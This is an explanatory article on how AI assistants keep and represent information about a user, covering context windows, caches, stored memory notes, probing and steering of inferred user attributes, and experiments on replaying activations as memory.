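# How AI assistants represent a particular user within and across conversations

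## What a language model keeps when a conversation ends

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that companies build around a large language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. The product picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many people share one model, yet the answers often fit the person asking. Someone who mentions a toddler gets different holiday suggestions from someone who mentions a bad knee. In many products, this adjustment now carries over to conversations weeks later.

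The user model is whatever information about the user affects an assistant's answers, wherever the system keeps it. People often guess wrongly about where that is. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes two opposite errors and advises people who make either one to ask where a given product stores information and how it reuses it. Some people think a chat assistant learns from every conversation and remembers its user's secrets. Others think the model produces each reply in isolation and that any continuity is a trick of the interface.

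An assistant meant to serve one person's wishes first needs something in its system that identifies that person. Otherwise it can only serve an average user, or whoever typed last. An assistant could understand every message and still have nothing that connects today's user with the one who wrote on Monday.

### Monday's conversation

Suppose that on Monday a user asks for something to play at a dinner party and adds, "I can't stand jazz." On Friday the same user opens a new conversation and asks for music again. (A conversation, or session, is one continuous exchange with an assistant. A new one starts with an empty context apart from what the system inserts.)

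A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. They store general information about music, such as the fact that John Coltrane played jazz. The weights are normally the same for every user, and answering a message does not change them, so they are the same after the user's remark about jazz on Monday as they were before.

The text the model reads has changed, though. The context window is the text that a model can read while producing its next words, and Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. It contains the product's instructions, the user's messages and the replies so far. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a size of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, where a token is a word or part of one. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a remark about jazz will stay in the window throughout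 an ordinary chat.

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for each text. To use earlier words, a layer also computes two more lists for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and mixes in the values of those that match best. If a user writes that they can't stand jazz, this process carries information from "can't stand" and "jazz" to the end of the message, where the reply begins, and makes the model less likely to suggest a Miles Davis record. The in-conversation user model is the part of the user model found in the activations during one conversation. Researchers can read some of it, such as the user's apparent age, with simple classifiers.

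Now the user writes back, "Something quieter?" The model has not retained the first message. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so the application continues the conversation by sending the earlier messages again, including the jazz remark. Developers can instead supply the identifier of an earlier response, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

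To avoid processing the same text on every turn, providers temporarily save the numbers the model computes from it, called keys and values. These saved numbers are known as cached states, or the key-value cache. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the system loads the saved numbers and computes only what comes after. OpenAI notes that this cache stores the numbers and not the words.

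The system looks up entries in this kind of cache by their text, not by user, so the cache is not a memory of the user. If anything changes in the opening text, the match fails from that point on. Two customers of the same application whose requests open with the same words can use the same entry, unless the developer separates them with a key. Caching reduces response time and cost, but according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the response is identical to the one the user would have received without it.

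### What is left on Tuesday

When a conversation ends, the machines discard the activations first, to free memory for other people's requests. The cached states last a little longer. Anthropic's developer service keeps them in memory, never in permanent storage, for at least five minutes, or at least an hour for a higher price, and deletes them soon afterwards. OpenAI's developer service keeps them for at most 24 hours.

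The conversation's text lasts longer than both. The provider usually has a transcript in the user's chat history or in its logs, and OpenAI lets developers keep a conversation as a stored object with a lasting identifier. A stored transcript affects Friday's recommendations only if something puts it back into the context window. Reopening Monday's thread does this, and the jazz remark then influences the model's replies as it did before, because the same conversation is continuing.

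If a user never starts a new thread, the context window eventually fills, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as it does. Near the limit, the application can ask the model to summarize the history and then replace the history with that summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users, cautions that details may be lost in the process. For example, a summary of a dinner plan might omit a passing remark about music.

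Without some special provision, then, Friday's conversation starts with nothing from the earlier one. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same situation in systems that carry out tasks with tools. These systems discard the whole session state (the instructions, the request, the steps taken and the finished product), so a returning user has to specify all the background again. According to the paper, this repetition is the main source of both annoyance and wasted tokens. The user who hates jazz only has to repeat one sentence, but an analyst with particular data formats and reporting rules can take a good part of the morning to explain them again.

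### Four routes from Monday to Friday

A little notation shows what the options are. In *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the unwanted effects of long-term memories, the researchers write an assistant's answer as

$$y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the text in the context window (the prompt), and $y$ for an answer drawn from the model's probabilities. On Friday $p$ is a request for music and $\theta$ has not changed, so nothing on the right-hand side depends on Monday's conversation. To affect the answer, the dislike of jazz has to enter through $p$, through $\theta$, or through the intermediate numbers computed between $p$ and $y$. Either the system or the user can add the words to $p$, so there are four routes.

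The commonest is stored text. On Monday the system saves a note, "User dislikes jazz", and on Friday it inserts the note before the user's first message. *PersistBench* treats the notes on a user $u$ as a set of statements $\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$ and joins them to the new question $q$:

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q]$$

Anthropic teaches the idea with almost the same example, in which a user states a preference on Tuesday and the system inserts a note about it into a conversation on Thursday. Such notes form a stored profile, which is text about a user that is kept outside the model and inserted into later conversations. The large consumer assistants rely on stored profiles. If there is too much text to insert whole, the system can use retrieval, which means searching the text and inserting only what it finds.

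Stored text preserves only what a person or the system wrote down. *STALE* (2026), a study of outdated memories, points out that a message reveals only part of a user's underlying state, and that passing intentions and word choice shape even that part. If a user can't stand jazz at dinner parties, for example, the detail about dinner parties is lost unless the system recorded it.

In principle, a system could instead save Monday's activations or cached states and load them on Friday, so that the model carries on as if it had just read the remark. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, treats the key-value cache as working memory by default, and as long-term memory only when a system deliberately stores the states and reuses them across sessions. Providers' ordinary caches don't qualify, because they expire within a day or so and match only identical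 openings. Saved states are also lists of several million numbers, so a user cannot open them and correct the line about jazz, as they could with notes. The survey rates such methods as strong on continuity and weak on correction and deletion.

The most drastic option is for a developer to train the model further on Monday's conversation until the preference becomes part of the weights $\theta$. Changing the shared weights would impose one person's taste on everyone, so the user would need a private copy of the model or a small private set of extra weights, which takes less compute and storage. Chat logs can also end up in the training data of a later model, but that is slow and also changes the model for everyone. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, list the drawbacks of keeping user information inside the model: limited capacity, difficult updates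 and frequent retraining. A stored note is easier to update, since it can be deleted in a second if the user comes to like jazz.

That leaves the user saying it again. It needs no machinery, and the information is as fresh as it can be.

Surveys classify memory in slightly different ways. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the routes above, distinguishing token-level memory (separate units outside the model that people can inspect and edit), parametric memory in the weights, and latent memory in the model's internal states. Xu and colleagues distinguish only external and internal memory. Lin distinguishes parametric, contextual and external layers. The contextual layer covers whatever is in the context window at the moment, including anything the user has just repeated.

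| What carries the fact to Friday | Lin | Hu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored text | external | token-level | external | nonparametric |
| Saved activations or cached states | no separate layer | latent | internal | parametric |
| Changed weights | parametric | parametric | internal | parametric |

The last column can mislead readers who compare papers, because "parametric memory" has more than one meaning. Han and colleagues use it for both caches and weights, though they note that the caches are usually short-lived. Lin uses it for the weights alone, as do Hu and colleagues. A claim that an assistant stores information about its user in parametric memory could therefore refer to a cache that disappears within the hour or to weights that last until someone retrains the model.

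*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by asking three separate questions about each mechanism: whether it has its own interface for reading and writing, whether it can change while the model is in use, and how long its contents continue to have an effect. It classifies the key-value cache as short-term and constantly changing, with no interface of its own. The paper doesn't cover prompt-based notes, which limits its use here because notes are what most users have.

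### Three tests for a handle on a person

Getting the word "jazz" into Friday's computation is one thing, and having hold of a particular person is another. A handle on a person is something that passes three tests:

1. It picks out this individual, as opposed to a type of person or whoever uses the account.
2. It is available in a new conversation without the user restating anything.
3. Changing it changes the answers.

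A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text, so two strangers who type the same words into the same context produce the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. The wording of a stored note may be no more specific, since millions of people dislike jazz. The system ties the note to a particular user by where it files it. *PersistBench* marks this with the subscript $u$ in $\mathcal{M}_u$, and Xu and colleagues also index each set of preferences by user. Both notations assume that users have already been told apart. In a consumer product, the login distinguishes users, but it identifies an account rather than a person, so a partner who borrows the user's laptop gets the same jazz-free playlist.

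Availability is easier to judge. Han and colleagues apply a similar test to every memory mechanism, asking whether it survives the current conversation or task. The activations from Monday's conversation do not survive, and a fact that the user must retype has by definition not survived. Reopening the old thread does not count as survival, because it continues the same conversation.

The test of changed answers excludes stored information that the assistant doesn't use. A transcript containing the user's full name may stay on the server after the conversation ends, but if the assistant never reads it, editing it would not change anything the assistant writes. Han and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that a memory should causally improve later behaviour, whereas a handle can also change it for the worse. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' definition of personalisation allows the same task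 to turn out differently for different users.

An experimenter can run the test on the jazz note by asking Friday's question many times with the note in place and many times with it deleted or reversed, then comparing the recommendations. A single pair of answers would prove little, because the system draws its words at random from the model's probabilities, and the same prompt can produce a recommendation for Fleetwood Mac on one run and Bach on the next.

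A note can pass these tests without being accurate. If the system had misread Monday's message and saved "User loves jazz", that note would be just as available on Friday as the correct one, and the system would probably recommend a lot of jazz.

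## Reading the model's picture of its user during a conversation

The user who can't stand jazz said so outright, but users also reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. Asking for fun things to do in retirement suggests an older user, and asking whether a dinosaur could eat a whole car suggests a child. Researchers have tried to find out how much of this information they can read from a language model's activations, and whether the model's answers depend on it.

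### Training a probe

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard University built TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard beside it. As the conversation went on, the dashboard displayed the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, inferred from the model's activations. The model was the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 Chat. Meta has published its weights, so anyone can run the model and record its activations, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT.

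To learn to read an attribute, the researchers needed conversations in which the user's attribute was already known. Labeled real conversations were scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat play the users. The artificial users came in four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three of socioeconomic status. The researchers also tried a non-binary category but dropped it, partly because the generated data confused gender identity with sexual orientation. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations just before the answer would come.

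A probe is a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from activations. Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer. For each possible value $k$ of the attribute, such as "older adult", training finds a list of weights $w_k$, as long as $h$, and a single number $b_k$. The probe then computes

$$\hat{p}_k = \sigma(w_k^\top h + b_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The product $w_k^\top h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the user is an older adult. Training adjusts $w_k$ and $b_k$ until these probabilities fit the labels, but does not change the language model. Geometrically, $w_k$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the current conversation's activations lie along it.

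TalkTuner's reading probes picked the right category in 94 to 98 percent of conversations, depending on the attribute. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time for age, a third for education and socioeconomic status, and half for gender.

Those scores are weaker evidence that the model represents its user than they appear. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on short runs of text from the same conversations, without the model's activations, and it reached 92 to 98 percent accuracy. The published reading scores all fell within its margin of error. The chatbots had written the artificial users to reveal the attribute, so almost any method can detect it from the wording. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. They show only that the information was in the text, from which the activations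 are computed.

### Changing the activations

A better test is to change the activations and see whether the answers change too. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what the model does. The TalkTuner group used the probe's own weights as the vector:

$$h' = h + N\,w_k$$

Here $N$ sets the strength of the push, which the system applies at several layers while the model writes its answer, without changing the words of the conversation. The dashboard gave users this control, so a person labelled "adolescent" could switch the label to "adult" and ask again. In the group's user study, people liked seeing the readings, felt more in control and used the readings to expose biased behaviour.

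In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up with several open-weight models, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) first measured how cues in the text change the probe's reading, for instance by deleting a single word and taking the reading again. They then edited the activations and measured how the answers changed. Across 120 requests, editing the internal user model had the same effect on the output as stating the attribute in the text. When they raised the reading for socioeconomic status in small steps, the prices of the items the model suggested also rose in steps.

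That result is expected if a statement such as "I'm retired" influences the answer through the direction that the probe found. It doesn't prove this, because a strong push on the activations could produce the same answers in some other way. But it does rule out that the probe found a pattern with no influence on the output, which the probe's accuracy alone could not do.

Steering along a probe's direction is also a blunt tool. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a better one by training a compressed user state that could be both read and written. They took two frozen copies of the same language model. The "teacher" reads a conversation, while the "student" sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as the user's level of education. One small matrix, $A$, compresses the teacher's activations to 128 numbers,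 and another, $B$, adds them to the student's activations:

$$v = A\,h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad h'_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + B\,v$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, until the student's answers match those the model gives after reading the conversation. Any correct information about the user in the student's answers must have passed through those 128 numbers.

The team then tried to flip the model's answers about its user, for example from male to female. In Llama 3.1 8B, a push along the new state flipped 78 percent of the answers. A push of the same size along the raw activations flipped 21 percent, and a random push flipped 13 percent. Changing the user's inferred intent also changed whether the model refused a harmful request, although the request stayed the same. But on average, the push also flipped 37 percent of the answers about attributes that the researchers were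 not trying to change. A model's estimates of a user's age, education and income seem to be correlated, much as these attributes are in the population.

### Readings from ordinary chats

Few people state their race and class when they open a chat. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 artificial prompts in which users did state them. They then applied the probes to users who gave only a name, a job or a taste in sport. Each training prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to track the user's attributes and not other people's.

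The probes generalized well. Given only a first name, the gender probe for Magistral, a model with 24 billion weights, scored 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every typically female name ranks above every typically male one. The gender reading for each occupation rose with its share of women in US labour statistics, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers could check where such associations might come from in OLMo, a small model, because its training data is public. Its gender readings for occupations correlated at about 0.8 with the gender balance in its training text.

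These readings are stereotypes, which are fairly accurate across a population but can be badly wrong about an individual. A male nurse who mentions his job will shift the gender reading toward female, because most nurses are women.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also asked GPT-5 to choose between careers for users whose favourite sport appeared in a memory note. It recommended the stereotypically male occupation in 82.7 percent of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5 percent when it was associated with women. When asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined more than 98 percent of the time. The sport affected the advice, but the researchers couldn't establish that it did so through an internal representation of the user's gender, because they had no access to GPT-5's activations and liking rugby could affect career advice in other ways.

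Probes may also be able to read a cue that has no effect on the model's answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language in Llama 3.2 3B, includes an experiment that varied the name with which a user signed off. It reports that probes could read the gender of the name with at most 72 percent accuracy, and that the user's writing style affected the answers but the name did not.

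Results are weakest for real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of conversations between language models and people who had also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. One of them, PRISM, has about 8,000 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Probes on two open models beat the baselines in some layers, but their scores were low. The best scored about 70 out of 100 at choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score 50. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, outright to guess users' attributes, it did better than always naming the most common group on only two of the seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

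The same researchers then ended each conversation with high-stakes questions, including what salary to ask for in a new job. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342. Between individual conversations, the gap could reach $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did, so a person who had been talking about travel and one who had been talking about job hunting could get quite different figures whatever their age or gender. This is consistent with the steering experiments, because a direction for gender can influence answers when an experimenter steers strongly along it and still matter little in an ordinary chat that hardly moves it.

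Probes do poorly on natural conversations partly because they are trained on users who state their attributes. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on such users and then tested them on natural chats with Llama 3.1, where the probes' score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 out of 1. Training on natural chats instead raised the score to about 0.7. The high accuracies in this field come mostly from artificial users who state or make obvious who they are, so they are a poor guide to what a probe would detect when someone asks for a recipe.

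A reading should match the model's picture of the user, even when that picture is wrong. If a model treats a woman as a man, a correct reading of its activations should be "man", even though her PRISM questionnaire records that she is a woman. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares readings with the model's "revealed belief", the attribute that its own later answers take for granted. Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, ended PRISM conversations by asking the model to write a made-up obituary of the user or the facts box of a Wikipedia biography, and a second model judged which gender the text assumed.

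The researchers used a decoder, a copy of the language model further trained to take in another copy's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. They can ask it what nationality the model believes the user is, for example, and it can handle attributes absent from its training data. On PRISM, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B gave the user's actual gender in 61 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. It agreed with the revealed belief in 73 percent of cases, more often than a probe trained on the users' real genders. Direct questions worked much worse for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so asking a model about its user may become less informative as models grow.

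The 73 percent figure covers only conversations in which the obituary and the biography agreed on a gender. Choi and colleagues found no usable test questions for other attributes, because the questions themselves biased the answers. For example, when asked to write a story about the user, the model nearly always produced a female character. The researchers also found that a decoder can read attributes well from activations that give little control over the model's behaviour. A decoder that used activations from a single middle layer read attributes about as well as one that used every layer, but when the researchers adjusted those activations until the single-layer decoder's answer changed, the model's behaviour mostly stayed the same.

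### How the reading changes as the conversation goes on

A reading can change as the conversation continues, because each new message adds to the text from which the model computes its activations. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tracked readings through 14,000 artificial conversations with three open models. Each simulated user began with an introduction that either stated an attribute or revealed none. The user then made six rounds of requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These requests mentioned either neutral items, such as bread, or items that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup. The researchers took readings after the introduction and after the first, third and sixth rounds.

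When users stated an attribute and then talked about neutral things, the models mostly retained it. Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 90 percent throughout, while OLMo 2 7B dropped to 67 percent for age by the last round. When users stated nothing but kept mentioning stereotyped items, the readings followed the stereotypes. The probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of the conversations with stereotypically Asian content, against 7.4 percent of the neutral ones. When these simulated users asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of their replies. But when one of them asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it described Korean street food and K-pop.

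The probes' readings sometimes contradicted what users had said about themselves. When a user's stated gender was followed by six rounds of items associated with a different gender, the probe for Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. The effect was stronger in Gemma, whose probe chose the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for some users, including those who had introduced themselves as white. The share of Gemma's answers that assumed the stereotyped gender also rose, by 8 to 26 percentage points depending on the pair of genders.

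Steering corrected much of this. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards the identity the user had stated, that identity became the model's most probable answer in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. For users who had not stated an identity, they pushed the activations towards "no information" instead, but the answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

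Real chats rarely contain so many stereotypes, and these probes were trained on stated identities, a kind of training that later transferred badly to natural chats. But the researchers also found evidence of the override without using the probes. They measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence about the user with each group's name, and gender stereotypes shifted those probabilities too.

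*Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller experiment in which the user changes partway through a conversation. One person writes the first two messages, and someone of a different age writes the next three. In one conversation, a child asks about dinosaurs and then says that his mother is taking over the computer. In another, the messages switch without warning from questions about a teddy bear to a memo about project deadlines. The author wrote four conversations for each of 12 combinations of ages and took readings of the user's age from Llama 3.2 3B. When the text announced the change, the age reading switched almost immediately. Without an announcement, it took up to two exchanges on average.

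The samples are small, and the probe may partly have responded to the change of subject from toys to office work. Such readings are also limited because the probe registers only a change of age category. A mother taking over from her son produces the same kind of shift as one person who stops playing around and starts writing like an adult. If another parent of her age and manner then replaced her, there might be no shift at all.

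### A type of person and one person

A representation of a particular user must meet three requirements: changing it must change the model's answers, it must be available in a new conversation, and it must pick out one individual. The steering experiments are good evidence that these readings meet the first requirement, at least in open models and under strong steering.

The direction $w_k$ still works on Friday as it did on Monday because the language model's weights haven't changed. It is the same for every user and contains no information about this one. The information about this user is in the number $w_k^\top h$, which measures how far the present conversation lies along the direction. That number depends on activations the model has to compute again from Friday's text, unless somebody saves Monday's activations and replays them. A person who writes in the same style on both days may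 get the same reading again within a message or two, and the model's treatment of them then looks continuous even though nothing has carried over.

The reading also describes a type of user rather than an individual. TalkTuner's four attributes allow $4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 72$ combinations, so a service with a billion users would have about 14 million people per combination on average. The probes cannot distinguish two users with the same readings, and steering either one towards "older adult" uses the same vector.

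Four attributes give only 72 combinations, but the number grows quickly as attributes are added. Thirty independent yes-or-no attributes give $2^{30}$ combinations, slightly more than a billion. Choi and colleagues generated data on 80 attributes with at least three values each, which in principle allows far more combinations than there are people on Earth. In practice such attributes overlap, as continent and country do, and the readings contain errors. If each of thirty readings were right 90 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, all thirty would be right for only about 4 percent of users. A matching program can compensate for errors by using more attributes, so the errors make it harder to single out a user but don't prove it impossible.

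The activations hold far more than any list of attributes. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for nearly all models of the usual design, different texts produce different activations, and gives a method for recovering the exact text from them. So two users with the same readings have different activations if they have typed different words. The recovered text may or may not be enough to single out one person, depending on what they wrote.

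In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise its customers after they switched to an anonymous service. They used an embedding model to turn each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content, and looked for the closest match among older conversations with known authors. They set the method to wrongly recognise at most 10 percent of strangers. It then correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of users in a small set of programmers working with coding agents, and for up to about 10 percent of users in a large collection of general chats. Using software to rewrite the messages and hide their authors' style made little difference.

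So a chat can contain enough to single someone out, more often for programmers than for people with everyday questions. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found similar evidence in public posts, where language models linked pseudonymous accounts to people by combining small details. None of this is evidence that an assistant forms such a fingerprint during a conversation and uses it to adjust its answers. The recognition in the chat experiment also depended on a file of earlier conversations labeled with their authors' identities. Without that file, the 3,072 numbers would still describe Friday's conversation in great detail, but they could not be used to identify its author. A model's weights can replace the file only for writers the model has learned to recognize from its training data, as in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026),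 where models named the people who wrote new texts.

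## Saving activations from one conversation and replaying them in the next

A system could save some of the activations produced by Monday's remark about jazz and insert them into Friday's conversation without the remark itself. Whether this can work depends on what those activations represent outside the text they came from.

### How a model ties a fact to a person

Suppose that on Monday the user, planning for two guests, writes, "Alice can't stand jazz. Bob can't stand opera." To answer a question about Bob, the model needs a record of which guest dislikes which music. Researchers call the problem of keeping track of such pairings the binding problem. The record has to be in the activations, because the user mentioned the pairings after the weights were trained.

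In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied the problem with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that language models mark a name and its country with matching tags. The model adds the tag, which is a vector, to the vector for the word itself:

$$z_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad z_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + c_k$$

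Here $f$ and $g$ depend only on the word, and $b_k$ and $c_k$ depend only on $k$, the number of the pair. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries without changing the words. The swap cut the accuracy of a version of LLaMA with 30 billion weights from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent. Using random vectors of the same length instead made almost no difference.

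The tags contain nothing about Alice or Bob. In a version with three name-country pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from a different task, about coloured shapes. The model still matched 71 percent of the names with the right country, compared with 88 percent for tags from the original task and 33 percent for guessing.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama 3 70B uses such tags to answer a question about a story. In each story, two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink. The model tags each character, container and drink as first or second. If the second drink is coffee, the model also stores copies of the tags for its character and container at the word "coffee", where they act as an address. When a question is about that character, the model copies the character's tag to the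 end of the question, where it acts as a pointer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves the information stored with the matching one. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. Llama performs two lookbacks, one to find that the answer is the second drink and another to retrieve the word "coffee".

They demonstrated this by copying activations from one story into another. In the receiving story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In the source story, the characters appear in the opposite order with new drinks, and the correct answer is tea, which comes first. When they copied the activations at the last position in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that depth the activations represented "the first drink", and the first drink in the receiving story was beer. The model answered "tea"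 only when they copied activations from later layers, after it had retrieved the word.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) moved activations between different texts, each listing four people and what they ate. Zhou took the activations that followed a question about one list and put them in place of those that followed a question about another. Qwen2.5 7B then answered with the food at the same place in the receiving list in 80.9 percent of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 72.0 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B in 51.3 percent. The models rarely gave the complete answer that belonged to the original list.

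Suppose a system saved the pointer to Bob on Monday and replayed it on Friday, after the user wrote that Carol is allergic to nuts and Dave to fish. The model would probably answer with Dave's allergy, because Dave is the second person in the new text.

Models use more than order of mention to link items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of twenty groups, each with three linked items, and found that position explained only about 20 percent of the answers about the middle of the list. There the models also searched by the name in the question, or followed a direct pointer to the answer word. A search for "Ann" can match any Ann in the current text and only there, so it isn't a lasting reference to a particular person. The direct pointer fails if the answer word isn't in the current text.

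These experiments used named characters, whereas the user of an assistant is usually just "I". If anything, this makes the difficulty worse, because every conversation has a user, and a tag for that role would fit whoever is typing.

### Storing a remark as a change in activations

A system could still save the effect of a remark without saving the tags. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, built this kind of memory, using a dislike of jazz as the main example. The language model's weights stay fixed. A small separate store records how a remark changes the activations and adds that change back in a later conversation.

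To write the memory, the system runs the model twice on an ordinary follow-up message, such as "I want to discover some new music." In one run the remark about jazz comes before the message, and in the other it doesn't, or some different remark takes its place. The system subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages the difference over the words of the follow-up message:

$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t \left(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

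Here $t$ runs over the positions in the message. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger where the model was less certain what would come next. The result $\Delta$, which Jumle calls a shift, is a steering vector that comes from a single remark by one user.

The system also needs to record when to use the shift. It averages the activations for the follow-up message from a run without the remark, suppresses the components that all texts have in common, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a key $k$, which describes the situation (someone looking for music) but not the remark. A matrix $M$ then links keys to shifts. Each new memory changes it by the rule

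$$M \leftarrow M + (\Delta - Mk)\,k^\top$$

Because $k$ has length 1, multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $\Delta$.

On Friday the user asks what to listen to while cooking dinner. The system computes a key $q$ for the new conversation in the same way and compares it with the stored keys. If the best match exceeds a threshold, a gate $g$ takes the value 1, and otherwise it is 0. The model's activations then become

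$$h' = h + \alpha\, g\, M q$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Jumle set the threshold so that about 5 percent of generic prompts would exceed it. The system writes and reads at three layers near the end of the network, because the effects were strongest there in early trials.

The study used two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 2 and 9 billion weights. It covered 41 statements about a user:

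- 15 broad leanings, such as being vegetarian or on a tight budget
- 8 dislikes
- 6 single choices, such as a favourite genre or country of residence
- 12 facts, such as a dog's name or the user's job

Each statement had its own memory. For comparison, Jumle ran the same questions with no memory and with the statement in the context window. As controls, the system added a random vector of the same length, the shift from another statement, or a shift from a neutral sentence. Jumle committed to the claims and the rules for judging them before the main study.

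Qwen3.5-9B graded the replies, including its own. Since a model may favour its own family, Jumle later had four more models grade all 34,200 replies. Jumle excluded one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, because it could not grade facts reliably. In 48 percent of the replies it marked as using a stored fact, the fact's word did not appear.

### Facts and broad preferences

The gate worked well on 50 unrelated prompts, where about 98 percent of replies were identical, token for token, to those the model gave with no memory. When Jumle removed the gate and the system added the shift everywhere, only 6 percent of the smaller model's replies and 10 percent of the larger one's stayed the same. The failures described below therefore happened in conversations where the memory was supposed to act.

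Facts hardly carried over. The test prompts required the fact without asking for it, as in a request for a birthday message to the user's sister, whose name the system had stored. When the fact was in the context window, 96 to 98 percent of replies used it properly, compared with at most 15 percent for the stored shift at any strength. Raising the strength made the model produce the word without using it. When Jumle asked the larger model for the dog's name at strength 2, it just repeated "Pepper".

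The shift contains little more than that word. The logit lens passes an intermediate vector through the model's output layer to see which words it makes most likely. Halfway through the network, the word for the fact ranked around 70,000th out of some 248,000 tokens, and it entered the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the layers. Similarly, when Zhou copied activations from a late layer of Gemma, the model often began with the first word of the other list's answer and continued with the current list's answer, which produced dishes such as "baked apple crumble".

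The models also could not reason from a stored fact. When asked whether the dog was called Pepper, and separately whether it was called Max, both models without a memory always answered "no", which was right half the time. With the fact in the context window, they were right 94 percent of the time. The stored shift never raised accuracy above the level without a memory. In the larger model, it made "yes" more likely whether or not "yes" was correct.

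The memory worked better for broad leanings, at moderate strength. The judge gave a reply 1 point if it was coherent and suited the user, −1 if it was coherent and went against the user's trait, and 0 otherwise. At strength 1, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one. Putting the statement in the context window raised it by 0.72 and 0.81, respectively. At strength 2, the judge rated 61 percent of the smaller model's replies and 41 percent of the larger model's as incoherent. At strength 3, it rated most replies as incoherent.

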